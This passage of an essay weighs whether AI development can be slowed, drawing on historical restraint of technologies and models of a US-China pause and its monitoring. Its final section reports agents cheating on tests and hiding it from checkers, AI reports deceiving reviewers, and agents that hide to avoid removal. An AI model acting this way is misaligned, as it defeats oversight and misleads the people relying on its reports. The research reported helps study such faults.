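The opposing argument is that people can still stop AI development because a few identifiable companies own the data centres that run the strongest models. Those companies can switch the models off and have recently paused training. People still direct most of the research at Google DeepMind, and even Anthropic's faster progress depends on researchers and chips that a government could regulate. Governments might need years to negotiate a complete treaty, but they could stop the leading American companies much sooner and use the time to negotiate. The argument that too little time remains works only if every useful response is slow, but Anthropic's models were withdrawn quickly in June.

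Self-improvement has probably not passed the point of no return. AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, though nobody knows by exactly how much, and people can still stop the process. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, self-improvement is the most urgent of the four dangers, and a government that waits for clear public evidence may act too late.

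Self-sustaining agents have not passed their point of no return either, as far as anyone knows. There is no confirmed case of a group of powerful agents that funds itself and has survived a serious attempt to remove it. But such agents would have good reason to hide, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence here than for the other dangers. People who want to release such agents can also start from published models.

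Dependence on AI does not yet prevent companies from halting the development of stronger models. Businesses might find it very expensive to give up the models they already use, but a halt would let them keep those. The danger of being unable to stop would be greater if armies came to depend on each new generation to keep up with their rivals. Even without military pressure, people could gradually lose influence as businesses and governments handed more and more decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better. Mowshowitz discusses this possibility in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. It could happen without anyone noticing when it became too late.

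Political entrenchment is the hardest to judge. In September, Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and a New York legislator, Alex Bores, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits. But three months earlier, Trump's administration had forced a leading company to withdraw its best models. It can restrain AI companies but is mostly choosing not to, and a later government could choose differently. That change would come too late only if AI passed one of the other points of no return first.

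## Has a dangerous technology ever been held back once people knew how to build it?

Governments can still restrain AI companies, but many people doubt that the restraint could last, because they think nobody has ever stopped a useful technology for long. Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn seems to support them, since nobody can put a drawn ball back. In *Superintelligence*, he also conjectured that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability technology could provide, unless research effectively stops.

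The conjecture gives no dates, and people can know how to make something without making it. Chemists still know how to make the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but the world has almost entirely stopped using them.

### Is the future already written?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream that will reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They think it is both inevitable and good that AI will take over virtually all human jobs, so they want to speed it up.

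The three also founded a start-up that depends on it, Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces and training data for AI. Its launch announcement, quoted in *You Better Mechanize*, gives its goal as "the full automation of the economy". Fortune reported that all three came from Epoch AI, so they know the data on AI progress well. But their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, and Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that a company short of talent benefits if talented people think their help won't change how AI turns out. Drago co-founded an AI company too, so both sides have a stake in the argument.

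Much of their evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method the world still uses to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. If Bell had given up, people would probably have had telephones anyway.

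Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant technology was invented by two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. Brian Potter found a lower rate when he checked about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 for *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. For 105 of them, more than one person had made a serious attempt or given a plausible description. For 72 (38%), more than one person succeeded or came close.

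Ordinary research overlaps much less. Clancy estimates in *How common is independent discovery?* that about 2 to 3% of scientific discoveries are made independently by someone else at about the same time. If an abandoned idea had a 3% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody would find it within twenty years would be 54% (0.97^20). At 10% a year, the rate Clancy uses to illustrate an important idea, it would be 12%.

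Nearly everyone can see that AI is important, so Barnett and colleagues are probably right that no single researcher or company could stop it by quitting. Bell and Gray's race to invent the telephone shows that an invention can survive the loss of one inventor. But both men were free to work on it and could hope to profit, so their race is weak evidence of what would happen if governments stopped every inventor.

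Useful inventions can also go unused for a long time. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, according to Grace (2022) in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Drago gives the example of the Aztecs, who put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport.

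### How strong is competitive pressure?

Barnett and colleagues have a better argument, which is about competition. They accept that governments can restrict nuclear power, because coal and gas do the same job. They say the real test is a technology that has no substitute and gives whoever adopts it a quick, overwhelming advantage. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

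Drago objects that nobody could prove this theory wrong, because its supporters can always say that any technology people didn't pursue was not advantageous enough. The objection is fair unless they name the decisive technologies in advance. Barnett and colleagues name nuclear weapons as one. They also concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give any country a meaningful advantage.

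The pressure to compete also depends on how dangerous rivals believe the technology is. Grace shows this with a two-player game. A player loses 1 unit by building the technology, but takes 10 units from the other player if only one of them builds it. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each player loses 10 units. Building alone is now worth −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 each gets if neither builds. But if the other player builds, building too is worth −6, which is better than the −10 from staying out. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

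With these payoffs, racing is always best if the risk of disaster is below 45%, and never best if it is above 90%. The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If a disaster meant losing 100 units instead of 10, both players would be better off holding back at any risk above about 8%, as long as each could trust the other to do the same.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can help cause a race to build it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest more on people's views of history than on technical facts, and that expecting this transformation creates pressure to get there first. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. That may be too hopeful, but countries have cooperated on some dangerous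 technologies.

### Stopping before anyone can build it

The clearest recent attempt to prevent an invention concerns mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not recognise it either. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

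In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria. They thought nobody would be able to build one for at least ten years, and asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it. Some of them had been working towards mirror life and gave it up.

Mirror bacteria were an unusually easy case for restraint because no company was selling them and scientists could still study individual mirror-image molecules. Those molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but scientists still disagree about how far that research should go. The restraint is only two years old, and no worldwide treaty enforces it. A better test will come when a laboratory could finish building mirror bacteria in a year or two.

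An earlier group of scientists tried to hold back knowledge that was much closer to being used. Before the United States had an atomic bomb, Leo Szilard and other physicists persuaded colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret from Germany. Grace explains that some authors sent papers to journals to establish their claim to a discovery, but asked the journals to delay publication. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and concluded from this that the United States was working on a bomb.

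The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some nuclear information secret in the United States from the moment anyone produced it. Scher and colleagues cite the law as a precedent for restricting AI research. It did not preserve the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which ended in 1949. Bostrom writes that spies helped the Soviet Union build its bomb, but that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Secrecy can therefore delay a determined rival, though perhaps not by much.

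Biologists had more success with a short pause. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. Regulators later relaxed the rules as the work proved safer than people had feared. The scientists used the pause to decide how to resume, and supporters of an AI pause want to do the same, but the biologists had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

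### Can countries give up weapons that work?

Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, and the first big attempt to bring them under international control failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections while the United States still had its bombs, and it refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites others who conclude from this that AI rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. It also notes that the post-war years were a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race.

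Later efforts achieved much more. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted enough bomb uranium for about 20,000 warheads, and American power stations used it as fuel. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. Governments have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

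South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had secretly built six bombs by 1989, when its government decided to end the programme. It dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and in 1993 told the world what it had done. International inspectors then checked its account. But South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium, and in 2007 armed intruders broke into the site where it was stored.

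The treaty has also had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, left and tested a bomb in 2006. Russia and the United States still have enough warheads to cause a catastrophe.

Barnett and colleagues are right that, by the test they chose, nobody prevented nuclear weapons. But dozens of rich countries could probably build them and have not, so overwhelming military advantage does not always defeat restraint. Some of these countries, such as Japan and Germany, rely on American protection, which partly substitutes for having their own weapons. This suggests that governments can make restraint more attractive by offering something in return, even when nothing fully replaces the technology.

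The ban on biological weapons was broader and much easier to break. The United States ended its own offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 countries began to sign a convention that forbids developing or stockpiling such weapons. Nearly all countries have now joined. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's main sponsors, but it secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing, partly through an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

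The convention had no inspectors who could have exposed the Soviet Union's cheating, and it still has none. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. No country openly has biological weapons today, which is an achievement. But these weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that uses them, so a nuclear power could renounce them fairly easily, and even then one of the two superpowers cheated for nearly twenty years.

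### Who stops a single scientist?

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it practical in the early 2010s for a small team to edit human embryos. An edit to an embryo can pass to all later generations, so many scientists agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society had broadly accepted it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited in an attempt to protect them from HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

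By 2020, about 75 countries had banned starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, although a few allowed exceptions. Nobody is known to have repeated He Jiankui's experiment, so restraint has mostly held for about a decade. Grace finds this notable because countries with very different cultures have barely pursued the technology, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

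Barnett and colleagues could reply, as they do about cloning, that governments have little reason to hurry, because a child whose genes are edited this year will not enter the workforce for about twenty years. The restraint may also not last. In 2025 several American start-ups said they wanted to make embryo editing safe enough to use. But after He Jiankui broke the rule in an experiment that led to the birth of three children, the rule continued to restrain nearly everyone else.

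### Reversing damage already under way

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Eleven years later British scientists reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica. By then factories had been making CFCs for about half a century, and the gases can stay in the air for decades, so someone could easily have argued that it was too late to act.

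In 1987 countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve production of CFCs. They tightened it repeatedly as the science improved and chemical companies developed substitutes. Richer countries paid for much of the change in poorer ones, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

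The hole kept growing until around 2000, more than ten years after the treaty, because so much of the gas was already in the air. It has since begun to heal. In their 2022 assessment, scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic. People who judged the treaty by its first decade might have concluded that it had failed.

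There was also some cheating, but scientists measuring the air noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen after 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years of the discovery becoming public. Anyone with the right instruments could detect this breach from far away, which would be much harder with a secret AI project. The success of the CFC ban disproves the general idea that people cannot reverse a danger once they have set it in motion. It does not contradict Barnett and colleagues' claim about irreplaceable technologies, because CFCs had affordable substitutes.

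### Is restraint more common than it looks?

Grace thinks that people make real choices about technology, and that economic pressure is weaker than most people assume. She lists valuable technologies that caution or ethics has slowed, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Restraint can therefore last for decades even when it may do great harm. Grace admits that some entries on her list, such as certain weapons, may not have been useful.

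Many other cases of restraint are probably missing from the record because restraint leaves little evidence. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, although many had thought them inevitable. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, wanted a 10,000-megaton bomb, and nobody built it. If South Africa had dismantled its bombs without ever announcing it, outsiders might have had little more than suspicions that the bombs had existed.

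Anyone who counts only finished technologies will underestimate how often people decided to stop developing one. *No True Scotland* illustrates this with the wooden towers, 400 to 700 feet tall, that the Kushan people built near modern Peshawar in the second century. Lightning eventually burned the towers down, while much smaller stone buildings survived elsewhere, so a historian who counted only surviving buildings would underestimate what people had built.

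But hidden cases can also make restraint look more successful than it was. In 1985 the biological weapons ban seemed to be working much better than it was, because the Soviet Union was hiding its programme. Some abandoned projects were also too expensive or would never have worked, so dropping them is little evidence of self-control. Nobody has a complete list of attempts, so it is impossible to calculate how often restraint succeeds.

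### Is AI different?

AI is harder to restrain than most of these technologies because it makes money at every stage. A mirror bacterium would take years of work before anyone could sell anything, and might never be worth selling. AI companies sell each new model and can use the revenue to build the next one. Armies also want AI, and it has no obvious substitute across the wide range of work it can do.

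Grace answers that a system likely to kill its makers has no real economic value, however valuable it seems. This gives the makers a reason not to build it if they believe in the danger. But a company might disagree about the risk, or accept it for the chance of enormous wealth, and Grace acknowledges that people could build such a system by mistake.

AI models are also easy to copy. South Africa could show inspectors its dismantled bombs and account for its uranium, but according to *The Closing Window* (2026), verifying that every copy of a model has been deleted is prohibitively difficult. If a trained model were catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to control all the hardware that could run it, which is much harder than restricting the training of new models. *The Closing Window* therefore argues that governments should also restrict weaker systems that could help to build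 dangerous successors.

AI resembles different technologies at different stages. A published model is like the published genetic sequence of a virus, because nobody can take it back. Training a much stronger model is more like enriching uranium, because it needs scarce equipment that only a few companies make. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so stopping it would mean holding back a technology before it is invented, as with mirror bacteria, but with far more money and military power at stake.

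None of the historical cases matches that combination, so they cannot show that a slowdown in AI would succeed. They do disprove the general claim that nobody can hold back a technology. Even Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology that they cannot give up forever, and slowing AI does not require giving it up forever. In the timing models, many of the most useful delays last between a few months and a few decades, and people have held back other technologies for that long.

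Anyone who argues that AI can no longer be slowed therefore needs evidence about AI itself, especially about whether rivals could catch each other cheating. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good reason not to rely on rivals' promises.

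## Could rival countries keep a slowdown going for long enough?

A government that cannot trust its rival's promises may refuse to slow down, because the rival could use the time to take the lead. American officials made this objection repeatedly in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Donald Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026).

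These objections apply to the United States slowing down alone. Johnson also expected Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another", although he rejected an international agency to regulate AI. If both countries slowed down, neither would have to give up its position. But each would need to know whether the other was complying and have enough time to respond if it was not.

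Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that Chinese experts see both American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so as ways of containing China.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Western experts generally put the United States about six months ahead of China, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). Other measures make the gap look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June, compared with 10 to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily, another state-run newspaper, put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages don't show how many months behind China is, because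 that also depends on how quickly scores are rising.

The gap also changes from month to month. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model to imitate another). Comparisons of public models may also understate the American lead, since Anthropic's fastest recent progress has been mainly in models it has not released.

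American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If they are right, China's progress depends partly on copying better American models, and would slow somewhat if those models stopped improving.

### Is a year or two enough?

Amodei proposes three steps to gain the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices. Anthropic has already begun this step. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

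*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the United States seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. It also suggests a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

The AI Futures Project supports these waiting periods but expects them to gain only months. Lifland reports its median estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic has also delayed a large training run by six weeks while continuing its other research. The project expects this to gain only two or three days, though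 it thinks its model slightly underestimates the gain.

Lifland mainly disagrees with Amodei about how much safety work remains. Lifland does not believe that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI's help. They may disagree partly because they have different goals. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20% and safety work halves it every two years, the risk falls to 10% after two years, which many people would call a great reduction. Getting it down to 1% takes almost nine years.

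A six-month lead is too short for either goal if the United States has to use it up by pausing. Scher and colleagues also estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### What would an agreement limit and check?

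The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the deal delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040. Companies would be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*, so that outsiders could check their work. *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026) describes the deal as basically an arms control agreement that lets research on aligning and controlling AI continue.

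The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much stricter than Plan A. It would halt AI development well below the level Plan A allows until scientists knew how to continue safely.

| | Plan A | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Slows progress, then pauses it from 2035 to 2040 at the level of top human experts | Bans training above 10^24 operations and research that leads towards superintelligence |
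| What may continue | Safety research and slow, open development before the pause | Use of existing models, and smaller training runs, with approval above 10^22 operations |
| How countries check | Declarations of compute, chip counts, audits of data centres and open research | Searches for hidden chips, inspectors at large sites, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers |
| How long it lasts | From an agreement in 2029 until 2040 | Until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades |

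The draft agreement would start with a council led by the United States and China, which other countries could join. Its members could sanction countries that refused to take part, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues accept that under the agreement the United States would give up its lead, companies would lose a lot of money, and inspections could expose secrets. In 2025 they thought the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it at once, but that the political will did not exist.

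Diplomacy has produced much less. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) explains that the dialogue would let them share testing methods and warn each other directly about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it involves no commitment to slow down. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would be useful, but it would not limit how powerful AI becomes.

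### How long could a leader stand still?

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, at the start of the 18-month takeoff described earlier. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

If the leader stops, the gap G shrinks by a + δG a month, where a is the follower's own research and δ is the share that diffusion closes. If a and δ stay constant, the follower catches up after

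T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

Suppose a leader stops 30 units ahead of a follower. Each month, the follower's own research closes 1 unit of the gap, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap. At first the gap shrinks by 5 units a month, so the follower seems to be six months behind. But when 15 units remain, diffusion closes only 2 a month, and near the end the follower relies almost entirely on its own research. Catching up takes about 12 months. In Gan's full model, where compute keeps growing, a follower six months behind also needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

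A leader that stopped alone could therefore pause for up to a year without losing its lead. If it spent the year on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29% in this scenario. If both countries paused for a year, the chance would fall to 27%. The main advantage of an agreement is that a joint pause can last longer. A two-year pause would lower the chance to 7%, and a three-year pause would lower it to 2.3%.

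All these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect the world from the other country's. If the danger lasts until the follower completes its takeoff too, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. An agreement would then also have to make the follower's AI safer.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the model, it can spend as little as 0.85% of its compute on making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed, and still finish first. But the takeoff then lasts almost four years, and the chance of catastrophe is still 72%, mostly because of the follower's AI. So a country that slows down alone may keep its lead but still face most of the danger.

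Some safety rules can increase the risk of catastrophe. In the model, a limit on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's AI but raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up and add its own risk.

### Why does the time to respond shrink?

Suppose both countries agree to pause, but the one that is behind secretly continues. The leader's response window is the time it has to discover this and restart before the other country overtakes it. If the leader can restart instantly, the window is as long as the other country needs to catch up.

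While both countries comply, neither improves its AI, so the gap between them stays the same. But their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower starts cheating after two years, it has the same gap to close but 16 times as much compute. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so its own research is four times as fast. Diffusion is no faster, so the time it needs to close the gap falls only by about half, from 12 months to 5.7.

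Inspectors who only compared the two countries' best models would see no change during those two years. The draft agreement's limits on research also matter, because better training methods would shorten the window further. Gan counts only the extra chips, not these improvements.

### How much checking would both sides pay for?

To work out how much monitoring an agreement needs, Gan gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 and leaves its rival with 0.6. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it ends its own pause, and both get 1.0.

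If p is the chance of discovery within the response window, a country has no reason to cheat when

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

This requires p, the chance of catching a cheat, to be at least 32%. Inspectors can miss many cheats and still deter cheating, because a country loses more if it is caught than it gains if it isn't. But a shorter window gives inspectors less time, so they need more staff or better equipment to reach the same p. Monitoring also costs money, and a country that gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing will not pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

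| Months into the pause | Follower's time to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of inspections reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months of the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

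Even an agreement that passes this test is fragile. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which in this example costs far more than either country would pay. Each country might also race because it expected the other to, although both would be better off pausing.

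### What do the dates depend on?

Gan writes that the inputs "describe a scenario; they are not estimates". Small changes to them can move the end of the agreement by a year or more.

| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
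| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| The leader would gain 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 months |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | It cannot start |

Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last for almost all of the planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the follower would not have enough time to catch up before the pause ends and the leader restarts on schedule.

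Matched safety research makes the pause safer. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8% while both countries comply. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for inspections. This assumes that inspectors can also check the safety research without raising costs much.

Gan chose the monitoring cost and most of the values countries place on each outcome. The six-month lead and the 12 months to catch up come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, but in reality, a false alarm might destroy an agreement that both countries were keeping. The model also assumes that each country acts as a single decision-maker, which isn't entirely accurate for either country and is especially inaccurate for the United States.

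The calculation also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive victory. In the simulation, a follower that cheats throughout the three-year pause still does not finish the takeoff first, because the leader restarts with far more compute and retakes the lead. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat. But cheating is a real danger if a lead of a few months is enough to disable the other country's data centres or weapons.

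The leader might cheat as well. Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond, but the leader's compute is also growing, which could shorten that time. If a secret advance by the leader becomes decisive after as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in the first 12 months of the takeoff, the agreement lasts only 12.4 months.

The threat to restart is also less believable when the risk of catastrophe is higher. Gan's game uses a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, whereas the takeoff simulation gives 80%. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so its threat wouldn't deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, racing would be safe enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement would then last only until month 10.4. The length of the takeoff matters little, since doubling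 it from 18 to 36 months only changes the original 18.9 months to 19.1.

### How late could an agreement start?

The 18.9 months are how long a pause can last once it begins, not a deadline for signing an agreement. Whether a pause can start depends first on how long the follower would need to catch up, which must be at least 6.9 months in Gan's example. If the follower relied only on its own research, the leader would need to be 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter.

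By the same formula, an agreement would last only about three months against a follower with a quarter of the compute and no diffusion. Epoch AI's 2025 survey found about five times as much known AI computing power in the United States as in China, which is close to that case. A six-month American lead would therefore be enough to start an agreement but not to sustain it. The lead could also shrink while the two governments negotiate.

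An agreement also has to start before the leader is too close to finishing. Suppose the leader's secret advance becomes decisive only when the takeoff is complete. By Gan's test, the remaining takeoff must take at least 6.9 months at full speed, so the pause has to start within about the first 11 months of the 18-month takeoff. A pause that starts after six months can last about a year at most, and one that starts after nine months can last less than six months. Halving the cost of monitoring would move the latest possible start from month 11 to about month 14, but an agreement signed that late would collapse almost at once.

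These dates count from the moment AI fully automates software engineering, and nobody knows exactly when that will happen. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, an agreement signed in 2029, as in Plan A, could come far too late unless companies had already slowed down. Plan A's five-year pause would also start close to the end of Gan's scale, where the model is of little help.

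Governments could gain time to respond to cheating by making inspections cheaper before they need them and by deciding in advance how to respond, since every month of argument uses up some of that time. Stopping the growth of compute would help most directly, because the response window shrinks only as the number of chips grows. If countries kept making chips but put them all in inspected data centres, as the draft agreement requires, a secret project could use only the chips it had hidden.

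Better security would also help. In Gan's model, halving diffusion raises the follower's time to catch up from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter raises it to only 13.5. Plan A's open research makes cheating easier to notice, but it also helps the follower catch up. Export controls give the United States more time to respond, but they may also convince China that it would do badly in any race that followed a failed agreement. In the model, a follower that expects a smaller share of control gains less from pausing and has more reason to cheat. Amodei's plan to negotiate with China while keeping export controls might therefore require more inspections than an agreement between countries that expected to do equally well in a race.

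## What would a successful slowdown leave unsolved?

If the United States and China agreed to stop companies from building stronger AI, and kept the agreement for several years, researchers would still have to use that time to work out how to make such AI safe. Governments would have to decide when to let development resume and how to stop officials from abusing their enforcement powers. People would still die of diseases that better AI might cure, and the world would still need protection from existing weapons, viruses and hacking tools.

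### Can anyone make stronger AI safe?

Researchers can already correct many faults in AI models, and AI agents have begun to do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten faults to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. An agent read the research on a fault, proposed a training method and tried it for about half an hour on one chip. It received a score after each attempt and could keep trying for up to two days.

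The score combined several tests so that narrow fixes scored low. A method that closed 81% of the gap to perfect behaviour on one test and 1% on another would score 9%, rather than the ordinary average of 41%. For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also helped on a test the agents had never seen. The agents beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who covered seven of the faults and had up to eight hours each. The comparison favoured the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not test and improve their ideas.

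This is real progress on faults that a test can detect. But Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by using test data and hiding this from the program that checked their code. Cheating would be harder to catch in research on faults that nobody knows how to measure, such as a hidden long-term aim. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems writing reports that convince reviewers that the AI has achieved something it hasn't. Such reports have occasionally fooled even reviewers who were told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

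Good behaviour also may not carry over from training to new situations. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and another on documents about AI systems behaving badly. They gave a third copy neither set, then taught all three to reason. On questions resembling the documents, the first copy behaved best and the second worst. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the copies showed no consistent difference, and on some tests the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better.

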